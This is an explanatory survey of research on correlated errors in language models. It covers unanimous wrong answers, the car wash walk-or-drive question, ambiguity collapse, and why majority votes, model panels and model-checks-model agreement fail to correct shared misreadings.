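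In tests of nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia from TriviaQA, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors, where the samples were unanimous, stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The comparison covers only model size within two families from 2024, so it doesn't show whether newer training methods have the same effect.

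A self-consistent error may occur because the model learned a false fact, because it took the question in an unintended way, or because the answer key is wrong. Tan and colleagues didn't separate these causes. Some TriviaQA questions are underspecified, so some of the errors could well come from shared readings, but how many is unknown.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One method, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

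That collapse in performance follows largely from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for having no spread across samples. Their probe results are more informative because a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, doesn't depend on the samples disagreeing. When trained and tested on the same dataset, probes scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. So unanimous errors are also harder, though not impossible, to tell from correct answers using the model's internal activations.

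### The car wash question

Samples can also agree on a misreading of a clear question. In February 2026 a user asked on the social network Mastodon whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get their car washed. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The four chat assistants in the post recommended walking, as if the question were how a person should cover 50 metres.

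In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a 100-metre version of the question, running each of several prompts 20 times at temperature 0.7.

| Added to the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| An expert adviser's role | 0 of 20 |
| The role, plus facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 6 of 20 |
| The role, plus an instruction to state the situation and task before the action and result | 17 of 20 |
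| The role, the facts and the instruction | 19 of 20 |

Adding a set of simulated background notes to the last of these prompts brought the score to 20 of 20.

The best evidence that the model misread the question is how it described the task when instructed to state it. With that instruction alone, the model described a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and a task about the person in the three wrong ones. The instruction gave the model no new information, yet it helped much more than telling the model that the car was in the driveway.

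About 10% of the failures don't seem to fit this account, because the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. These look more like reasoning errors. When Jo followed up on wrong answers to the bare question by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model corrected itself 95% of the time, though that question nearly reveals the answer.

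A March 2026 follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the same short prompt on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model recommended driving in all 100 trials. Jo didn't test the question alone on this model, so the prompt's effect, if any, is unknown.

The same instruction worked badly inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a job-interview coaching product, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 0 of 20 with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. According to Jo, other lines in the prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", pushed the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. In one informal trial, a reply began with "Short answer: Walk", followed by reasoning that the car had to be there and, at the end, advice to drive. But the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and Jo didn't run a test that changed only the order of the instructions.

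#### More models and more questions

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked 53 models the 50-metre question ten times each and required them to choose "walk" or "drive". Of the 38 models that gave the same answer every time, 33 chose "walk", which is wrong, and five chose "drive". The other 15 varied. Wunderlich published the test for Opper, which sells access to models and tools for adding context to prompts, and so has a commercial interest in the failures. The question is clear once someone thinks about it, but only 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same choice said to drive.

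A model can give the correct answer while misreading the question. Perplexity's Sonar Pro model chose "drive" in four of Wunderlich's ten runs. Its reason was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed a test for this problem. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit reverses the sensible choice. In one pair a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. For the car wash, the matching question would be whether to walk there to buy a gift card. A model that recommends driving in both cases isn't responding to whether the car is needed. If $p_A$ is how often a model picks the more demanding action when it is necessary, and $p_R$ how often it picks that action when it isn't, Li and colleagues define selectivity as

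$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in essentially every scenario where the constraint applied, but it chose the demanding action 18% of the time when it was unnecessary, for a selectivity of 0.82. For GPT-5.4, the two rates were 92% and 31%, for a selectivity of 0.61. Across ten models, the rate of unnecessary choices ranged from 12% to 39%, compared with 10% for human raters. The human rate is somewhat too low, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

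Jo's first study had no version of the question where walking was right, so part of the jump to 17 of 20 could be a general shift towards driving. The task statements make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on each of four models, and only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity.

In a broader set of questions given to 14 models, the car wash question was typical of problems in which an object has to be at the destination. The models got these right 61.5% of the time on average. For other unstated constraints, such as a service that a shop doesn't offer, the averages ranged from about 82% to 93%.

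*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the car wash only as an opening example. Its 1,145 requests rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that prompt calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. These rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until a strong model failed and kept the ones that made it fail.

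Wu and colleagues also retested four models on some of the failed items with the misleading framing removed, and the models got more than 90% right. The researchers conclude from this that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. However, they retested only cases where the model had noticed the problem in its first answer and complied anyway. Cases where the model noticed nothing would have tested that conclusion much better.

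#### Current models

The newest models in these studies date from spring 2026, so their failure rates may not apply to current models. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a May 2026 blog post by chorrocks, reported that most systems still failed, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. A later page from Opper shows Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6 choosing to take the car. One answer on that page cites the published test and the models known to pass it. The question is now famous, so a model may answer correctly because it has seen the solution. New pairs like those of Li and colleagues are a better check.

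The success of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on the mutual fund questions may not carry over to the car wash question either. Those models were shown both alternatives, but nothing in the car wash question draws attention to where the car is.

### Spread among samples as a sign of ambiguity

A program cannot reliably detect ambiguity by measuring how much sampled answers differ. Because of semantic collapse, the samples for an ambiguous question can all agree. Answers to a clear question also vary when the model is uncertain about a fact.

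Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, give definitions that make the difficulty precise. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of answers that an unlimited number of competent people would give, and $p$ the model's own distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself, is the entropy of $p^*$. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance, is how far $p$ lies from $p^*$:

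$$U_{\text{ale}} = H[p^*], \qquad U_{\text{epi}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The spread among samples estimates $H[p]$, the entropy of the model's own answers, and doesn't directly reflect either quantity. The table gives an example in bits, with illustrative probabilities, for a question with two candidate answers, Holloway and Johansson.

| Situation | People's answers, $p^*$ | Model's answers, $p$ | Spread, $H[p]$ | $U_{\text{ale}}$ | $U_{\text{epi}}$ |
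|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question, model gives both readings | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clear question, model is guessing | 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous question, samples collapse | 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Clear question, model has the answer | 100% / 0% | 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |

A model that is guessing has the same spread as one that gives both readings of an ambiguous question, and a model that has collapsed onto one reading has the same spread as a well-informed one. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues proved the general result that different combinations of ignorance and ambiguity can produce the same predictive distribution, so no calculation that uses only that distribution can tell them apart. Drawing more samples improves the estimate of the model's distribution $p$ but gives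 no information about the true distribution $p^*$.

Results on real questions match the theory. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, drew ten samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1. They tested how well semantic entropy identified the AmbigQA questions that annotators had labelled ambiguous. Its AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance, and counting the distinct answers did no better. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73, so the activations contain information about ambiguity that the answers don't show.

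Ambiguity also makes the spread of answers less useful for predicting errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that error rates rose clearly with uncertainty on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Their example is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The game has 256 levels, but the difficulty stops rising after 21, so both numbers are valid answers. Because the answers varied, a predictor using semantic entropy alone put the chance of an error at 73.8%. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity brought the predicted chance close to zero.

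That estimate improved error prediction in most of their tests, but they tuned their methods on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they reported results for, which may exaggerate the gains. They also accepted any answer that matched one of the listed valid answers. A confident answer to a reading the asker didn't intend therefore counts as correct, and their predictor isn't meant to flag it.

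Studies disagree on how much ambiguity weakens uncertainty measures. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that Tomov and colleagues found the usual measures close to random on ambiguous question sets. *MAQA* (2024), a study of questions that have several correct answers at once, found a milder effect. Uncertainty measures lost much less accuracy on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than on questions that call for a list, which *MAQA* attributes to most ambiguous questions still asking for a single answer. This is also consistent with collapse. If a model answers an ambiguous question as though it had one meaning, the ambiguity adds little spread to its answers, so it barely reduces the measure's accuracy but also goes undetected.

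### Why samples settle on one reading

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) points out that a program draws each answer independently, so nothing pushes a new answer away from earlier ones. This partly explains why repeated samples settle on the same reading, but only if the model strongly favours that reading to begin with.

Sampling settings have a modest influence. When Richter and Papadakis raised GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, detrimental collapse on the original MBPP tasks fell from 15.1% to 10.3%. They spread their requests over separate sessions and access keys in case companies were returning stored responses instead of generating new ones, and also found collapse in a model with public weights.

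Researchers usually suspect that training makes one reading dominate, but there is little direct evidence. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored outputs, tends to narrow its responses to a few likely ones. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training as causes, but leave both for future work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute what they call ambiguity collapse to the way companies train and deploy models, but their paper is conceptual and includes no measurements. Researchers could test these ideas by comparing the same model before and after a given stage of training, on questions with known readings, but none of the studies in this section did so.

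Memorised solutions could also produce unanimous programs. Richter and Papadakis argue that memorisation isn't the full explanation, because collapse also occurred on LiveCodeBench problems published after the models' training data ended. But inability is the most likely cause of unanimous failure on those problems, so these results don't settle whether memorisation contributes to shared misreadings on MBPP.

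The influence of a prominent detail has much better experimental support, at least for questions like the car wash. Li and colleagues varied the distance between 10 metres and 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models with public weights preferred "walk" to "drive". If a model had worked out that the car must be there, distance shouldn't matter. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened with distance, following a similar curve to the one for a trip to a coffee shop. Mentioning the car shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which wasn't enough at short distances. Six models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

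The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but only because its initial preference for walking was weak. The same model chose "drive" once in Wunderlich's ten runs, so its answer also depends on how the question is asked. Wu and colleagues found a related pattern in their impossible requests, where models avoided the trap less often as the amount of irrelevant numbers increased. These experiments explain why every sample makes the same mistake when the wording contains a strong cue, but they explain little about questions like the one about the snake, where no detail points to the 1967 film.

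For such questions, a missing fact about the second film may be enough. In other cases the model may be able to recognise the ambiguity but not mention it, like most of the models Su and Cardie tested. Richter and Papadakis acknowledge that their method can't separate these cases. A model could produce ten identical programs either because it never represented another interpretation or because it represented one and left it out.

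## Why more votes do not correct a shared reading

If a model reads a question as intended in only three samples out of ten, a majority vote is less likely to be correct than a single sample, and adding more votes makes it less likely still. Voting picks the most common answer, even when that answer is common only because most samples misread the question in the same way.

### The vote as a mixture of readings

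Cole and colleagues' idealised system first settles on a meaning and then looks up an answer. Suppose each sample works the same way. It adopts reading $r$ with probability $q_r$, then answers correctly under that reading with probability $c_r$. Let $a_r$ be the correct answer under reading $r$. If every reading has a different correct answer, and a mistake under one reading never happens to produce the correct answer to another, then

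$$\Pr(\text{answer} = a_r) = q_r\, c_r$$

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote converges on the most probable answer. When mistakes scatter over many different wrong answers, as Wang and colleagues hypothesized, the winner is the $a_r$ with the largest product $q_r c_r$, which does not depend on what the asker meant.

In the simplest case there are two readings, and every sample answers correctly under the reading it adopts. If a share $q$ of samples take the intended reading, the chance that a majority of $n$ samples (with $n$ odd) give the intended answer is

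$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

| Samples | Vote is right, $q$ = 30% | Vote is right, $q$ = 70% | Intended answer appears at least once, $q$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 78.4% | 65.7% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 99.99% |

Factual mistakes can change which reading wins. Suppose 60% of samples take the intended reading but only half of those are factually correct, while 40% take the other reading and 90% of those are factually correct. The correct answer to the intended reading then gets 30% of the votes and the correct answer to the other reading gets 36%, so the vote converges on the unintended answer even though most samples take the intended reading. An obscure reading can therefore lose because the model adopts it less often or because the model makes more mistakes when it does.

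The intended answer needs more than half the votes only when there are two candidates. Yadav and colleagues' question about a fund's returns has five defensible readings. If a model takes the intended one 30% of the time and each of the others 17.5% of the time, and always calculates correctly, a large vote returns the intended figure. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a theoretical paper about combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives a guarantee for such cases. If there are $M$ possible answers and the correct one is more probable than each rival by at least $\theta$, a vote of $n$ samples is correct with probability at least

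$$1 - (M-1)\,e^{-n\theta^2/2}$$

With five answers and a lead of 12.5 percentage points, this bound guarantees 95% accuracy from 561 samples. The bound is conservative, so far fewer may be enough. But if an investor meant one of the 17.5% readings, every extra sample makes them more likely to get the wrong figure.

### Outvoted readings and missing readings

The last column of the table shows why it matters whether the intended reading loses the vote or never appears. When each sample has a 30% chance of giving the intended answer, at least one of nine samples gives it in 96% of runs, but it wins the vote in only 9.9%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely to appear but less likely to win. A method that doesn't count votes could still recover an outvoted reading, for example by showing the asker both answers.

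The earlier model reads the snake question as being about the 1967 film 95% of the time and names Scarlett Johansson in 5% of samples. With nine samples per run, her name appears at least once in 37% of runs and wins the vote outright in fewer than 1 in 10,000. The other 63% of runs contain no correct answer to select. By the same calculation that Richter and Papadakis used, it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a 5% reading at least once. No number of samples is enough if the model has no information about the remake.

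Researchers can measure both kinds of loss by comparing a vote with an "oracle", an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever one is among the candidates. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, drew 12 candidate answers per question from one model, Qwen3-235B. On GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, voting was right on 33.3% of questions and the oracle on 53.0%. So the correct answer was among the candidates but not chosen on about 20% of questions, and absent on 47%. Many of these failures must come from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning, but the same comparison would work on a set of questions with known readings.

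Asking the model to check its candidates didn't recover the lost answers. When Liu had a single model score each candidate from 0 to 10 and returned the highest-scoring one, accuracy on GPQA fell to 26.3%.

Aksu's main result is that a checker's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $\beta/\alpha$, where $\beta$ is the probability that it accepts a correct answer and $\alpha$ is the probability that it accepts a wrong one, provided that its mistakes are independent of the answerer's. Suppose the checker is a copy of the model that takes the intended reading 30% of the time, and it accepts an answer only if the answer fits its own reading. Then $\beta$ is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.7, and an answer that began with a 30% chance of being right has only a 16% chance after approval. Aksu also shows that no series of checkers working from the same evidence can beat the best decision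 based on that evidence. If the wording of the question is the only evidence of what the asker meant, rereading it can at most produce the best guess that the wording allows.

### What jury theorems assume

The usual mathematical argument for majority voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version, which assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter's probability is instead below one half, the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong.

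Repeated samples from a model can easily fail to be both independent and right more than half the time. On a single question, the program draws the samples independently, but the model may take the intended reading less than half the time. Across a whole benchmark, the model may be right far more than half the time, but its samples aren't independent. If the first answer to a question is wrong, the question is probably one the model tends to get wrong, so the second answer is more likely to be wrong too.

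The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Votes become independent once we hold fixed everything the voters share, including language and concepts. But some of those shared circumstances are misleading, and voters who face them are usually wrong. The entry adds that an ambiguously defined problem has an ambiguous standard of correctness. We can't apply the theorem to the snake question until we decide which film counts.

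Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, dropped the assumption that each juror receives a separate signal about the truth. In their model, all jurors see the same evidence, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal interpretation. But the chance that the verdict is true approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. In one of their examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and adding jurors doesn't help because they all see the same hair.

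When a question is ambiguous, the right answer depends on what the asker meant, and the wording is evidence of that meaning. Suppose 70% of people who ask the snake question mean the 1967 film. An ideal reader who sees only the question should answer "Sterling Holloway" and will be right for 70% of askers. A large panel of good readers will give the same answer, so it will also be right for 70% of askers.

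In the published version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2004) add that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how strict the standard is. Similarly, someone who needs to be 95% sure which film the asker meant can't reach that certainty by counting answers, because even a unanimous panel leaves the probability at 70%.

Voting fails on the car wash question for a different reason. Many models reach the ideal interpretation less than half the time, which Dietrich and List's competence assumption rules out. The wording isn't misleading, since only driving gets the car to the car wash. A better reader could answer from the wording alone, without the extra information from the asker that the snake question needs.

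Unanimity can even count against an answer. *Too good to be true* (2016) considers police line-ups, where witnesses often fail to identify a guilty suspect. A long run of identical identifications is therefore unlikely in a fair line-up and begins to suggest a biased one. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect, the probability of guilt is highest after five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide less evidence of guilt than three. The effect depends on honest witnesses disagreeing fairly often, so it doesn't apply to an easy factual question, where a model that reads the question as intended would also give nine identical answers.

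### The voting floor and the effective number of votes

Aksu extends the analysis from one question to many. Let $S$ stand for everything the voters share on a given occasion, and $p(S)$ for the probability that a voter is right in those circumstances. For samples from one model, $S$ is simply the question. If $p$ is the average of $p(S)$, the correlation between two voters' errors is

$$\gamma = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p(S))}{p(1-p)}$$

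As the number of voters grows, the share of questions on which the majority is wrong approaches

$$\Pr\left[\,p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right]$$

as long as $p(S)$ is never exactly one half. Aksu calls this the shared-cause voting floor. Adding voters can't remove these errors, although a small vote sometimes has a lower error rate than a very large one.

Suppose every question in a benchmark has two candidate answers. On 80% of the questions, a model takes the intended reading in 95% of samples, and on the other 20% it does so in 30% of samples. A single sample is right 82% of the time on average. A majority vote of nine samples gets almost all of the first group right, which adds four percentage points, but it loses four points on the second group, so accuracy stays at 82%. With 25 samples it drops to 80.3%, and with more it approaches 80%. An evaluator who saw only the overall score for nine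 samples might conclude that voting had made no difference, when it had helped on most questions and cut accuracy on the rest from 30% to about 10%.

Aksu also calculates how many independent voters a correlated group is worth. If $n$ voters have error correlation $\gamma$, their vote share varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. This number can never exceed $1/\gamma$. In the imaginary benchmark, $\gamma$ is 0.46, so nine samples are worth 1.9 independent votes and no number of samples is worth more than 2.2.

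The effective number describes how stable the vote share is, but it doesn't determine the floor. If the model took the intended reading in 60% of samples on the harder questions instead of 30%, its errors would still be correlated, but no question would fall below one half, and a large enough vote would get every one right. To predict whether voting will help, an evaluator needs to count the questions that fall below one half, which takes repeated samples and an answer key.

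### Panels of different models

Sampling one model repeatedly can't remove that model's own tendencies, so an obvious remedy is to ask several models. Liu tested a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every question once without seeing the others' work, and the panel's answer was the most common one.

Liu's formula for predicting the result uses three measurements from questions with known answers. They are the models' average accuracy $a$, the average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, and $s$, the probability that a model that is wrong gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. Liu calls that answer the attractor. The underlying model has three steps:

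1. Draw a probability $p$ of being right for the question, from a beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) with mean $a$. The higher $\rho$ is, the more $p$ varies from question to question.
2. Make each of the $M$ models right with probability $p$, independently of the others.
3. Have each wrong model give the attractor with probability $s$, and otherwise a wrong answer of its own.

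The shared-error floor is the probability that all $M$ models agree on the same wrong answer:

$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Suppose four models each have an accuracy of 0.9, with an error correlation of 0.3 and an attractor probability of 0.5. Then $k$ is 2.33, and the four fractions in the product are 0.10, 0.37, 0.52 and 0.61. The first model is wrong 10% of the time, the second is wrong 37% of the time when the first is, and so on. All four are wrong with probability 0.0116. Multiplying by $0.5^4$ gives a floor of about 0.0007, or 7 questions in 10,000. With independent errors, the floor would be $0.1^4 \times 0.5^4$, about 0.000006, so the correlation makes a unanimous error more than 100 times as likely.

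A shared misreading is especially likely to produce matching answers. Models that make arithmetic slips get different wrong numbers, but models that read the snake question as being about the 1967 film and have the right facts all name Holloway. If every wrong model misreads the question the same way, $s$ is 1 and the floor is 0.0116. If the wrong models are equally likely to adopt either of two unintended readings, $0.5^4 + 0.5^4$ replaces $s^4$, and the floor falls to about 0.0014.

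Liu's floor leaves out errors made by a majority that isn't unanimous. It also shrinks as the panel grows, whereas Aksu's floor is the error rate that remains however large the panel gets. Under Aksu's theorem, the majority of a very large panel is wrong on about 4.5% of questions, given the same accuracy and correlation and a single shared wrong answer.

#### Results on seven benchmarks

The table gives Liu's results for the four-model panel.

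| Benchmark | Panel accuracy, measured | Panel accuracy, predicted | Unanimous and wrong, measured | Unanimous and wrong, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 97.3% | 97.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 95.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 75.9% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 70.0% | 75.6% | 0% | 1.1% |
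| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.3% | 53.1% | 0% | 1.6% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 38.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 46.1% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

The predictions are mostly close, with the largest error on AIME-2025, which has only 30 problems. The version with one attractor predicted a floor of 41.1% for MMLU-Pro, nearly three times the measured value, so Liu's predictions in the table allow for several attractors. The ten answer options on MMLU-Pro also make models give the same wrong answer more often than they would on open questions.

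The formula's inputs come from the same labelled questions as the results it predicts, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast for new questions. In a stricter test, Liu took the pattern of wrong answers from six benchmarks and predicted panel accuracy on the seventh. The average error was about the same, but the prediction still used accuracy and error correlation measured on the seventh benchmark. To measure these for ambiguous questions, someone would first have to establish the intended readings, which is the information the vote was supposed to supply.

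The error rate among unanimous answers can also be high even when the floor is low. On GPQA, all four models agreed on only about 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those answers did not match the key. Unanimous answers were thus graded correct 76.9% of the time, compared with 99.5% on MATH-500. Grading accounts for part of the gap, since Liu found that two of the six were correct answers in a different format.

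#### How much variety different models add

Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the Qwen family, and 0.47 between models from different families. By Aksu's formula, four votes at these correlations are equivalent to about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 independent votes. Using different models helps, but four votes are still equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

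On AIME-2024, repeated sampling from Qwen3-235B stopped improving after about eight samples and was 43.3% accurate with 32. The four-model panel reached 70.0% with four answers. Some of that gain came from including stronger models, since removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised the panel's accuracy to 77%. When Liu matched the two kinds of panel on average accuracy, panels of different models still had an advantage of 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on AIME-2024, but almost none on AIME-2025 and GPQA (−0.8 to 3.6 points).

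Using a variety of models corrects a misreading only if enough of them favour the intended reading. Suppose one model chooses the intended reading 90% of the time and two others each choose it 20% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right only about 33% of the time, because the two models that usually misread the question can outvote the first.

### False agreement between two models

Developers often use one model to check another and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version of this, in which two models independently judge whether the same claims are true. They define false agreement as both models accepting the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the rate of false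 agreement is

$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2$$

where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of model $i$'s errors.

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. False agreement cannot exceed the error rate of the more accurate model. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it would be 0.5% if the errors were independent and 5% if the less accurate model shared every mistake the better one made.

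Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights from five families. They compared pairs within and across families using probes trained to tell true claims from false ones. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

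The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, have a false agreement rate of 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that rate to 8.2%. But if the models in the more varied pair each accept 23% of false claims, the rate is 9.9% and the advantage is gone. Something similar happened in the experiment, where two of the families each had only one model, which was less accurate and could appear only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left those families out, leaving models of similar size, one type of probe still showed a gain of about one percentage point and the other showed none.

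These family comparisons concern probes, so they are only indirect evidence about written answers. The researchers also compared probes and answers directly, after adjusting the models' yes-or-no answers to accept as many claims as the probes did. The false agreement rate was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the first type of probe, mainly because the answers were less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli (2026), which found that a panel of nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By Aksu's formula, that corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.44.

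Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without an answer key, by presenting each claim alongside its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72, and both also accept that it is greater, they must share an error. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the check doesn't detect its mistake. Shared misreadings will usually be consistent in this way. A model that reads the question as being about the 1967 film will accept that Sterling Holloway voiced the snake and reject that he didn't, even if the asker meant the remake.

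### Agreement on the same wrong option

Multiple-choice tests make it easy to see whether models that fail a question choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't explain how it counted questions that only one or two models missed, where a high figure is almost automatic.

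A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten percentage points above their average of 74.6%, so it would be useful to someone who didn't know which model was best. The vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, which is another possible reason, besides shared errors, that it scored below the best model.

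On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses would include the right option on 98.7% of four-option questions. A correct answer or an intended reading that appears only once among 15 may be a lucky guess.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed far more data, from two public leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions. They calculated how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong.

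| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The random baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. Test writers usually include a plausible wrong answer, so even models with nothing else in common should agree somewhat more often than the baseline. This agreement still weakens a vote, because the wrong answers concentrate on one option.

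More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On HELM, a model whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average agreed with an average model's errors about 5.5 percentage points more often. Sharing a company added 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company mattered more, adding 6.6 points compared with about 1.4 for accuracy.

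One possible reason is that strong models answer most clear questions correctly, so a larger share of their remaining errors comes from ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys. If so, better models would keep agreeing on "wrong" answers even if they shared no misconceptions. The leaderboard data aren't enough to test this because they record which option a model chose but not how it read the question.

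Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers in place of the answer key. The substitute key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever both models made the same mistake. A model that grades answers under an unintended reading of the question will likewise accept any wrong answer that shares that reading.

### How many shared errors are misreadings

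Liu, Gorbett and colleagues, Manrique and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues measured shared errors of every kind, so their results give only an upper limit on how often shared misreadings caused wrong answers on the questions they used. Liu's four models were unanimous and wrong on 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, so unanimous misreadings can't have caused wrong answers on more than those shares. According to Gorbett and colleagues, Kim and colleagues' pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on an average of 9.2% of HELM questions and 17.7% of Hugging Face questions, which sets a similar limit for pairs.

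The true shares are probably well below these limits. Manrique and colleagues suggested a likely cause of difficulty for each of their ten hardest questions. Two questions required a document that the models didn't have, one concerned a recent court ruling, and two had "both" or "none" as the correct option. One of the five questions that all 15 models missed was marked "Ambiguous". Another concerned a contested legal doctrine, which might also involve a difference in interpretation. These labels are the researchers' judgements about a small and unusual group of questions, so they can't support a general estimate.

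The limits also apply only to misreadings that the answer key marks as wrong. None of these figures include a misreading that the annotator shared with the models. Real search queries, such as those in AmbigQA, may also be ambiguous more often than exam questions.

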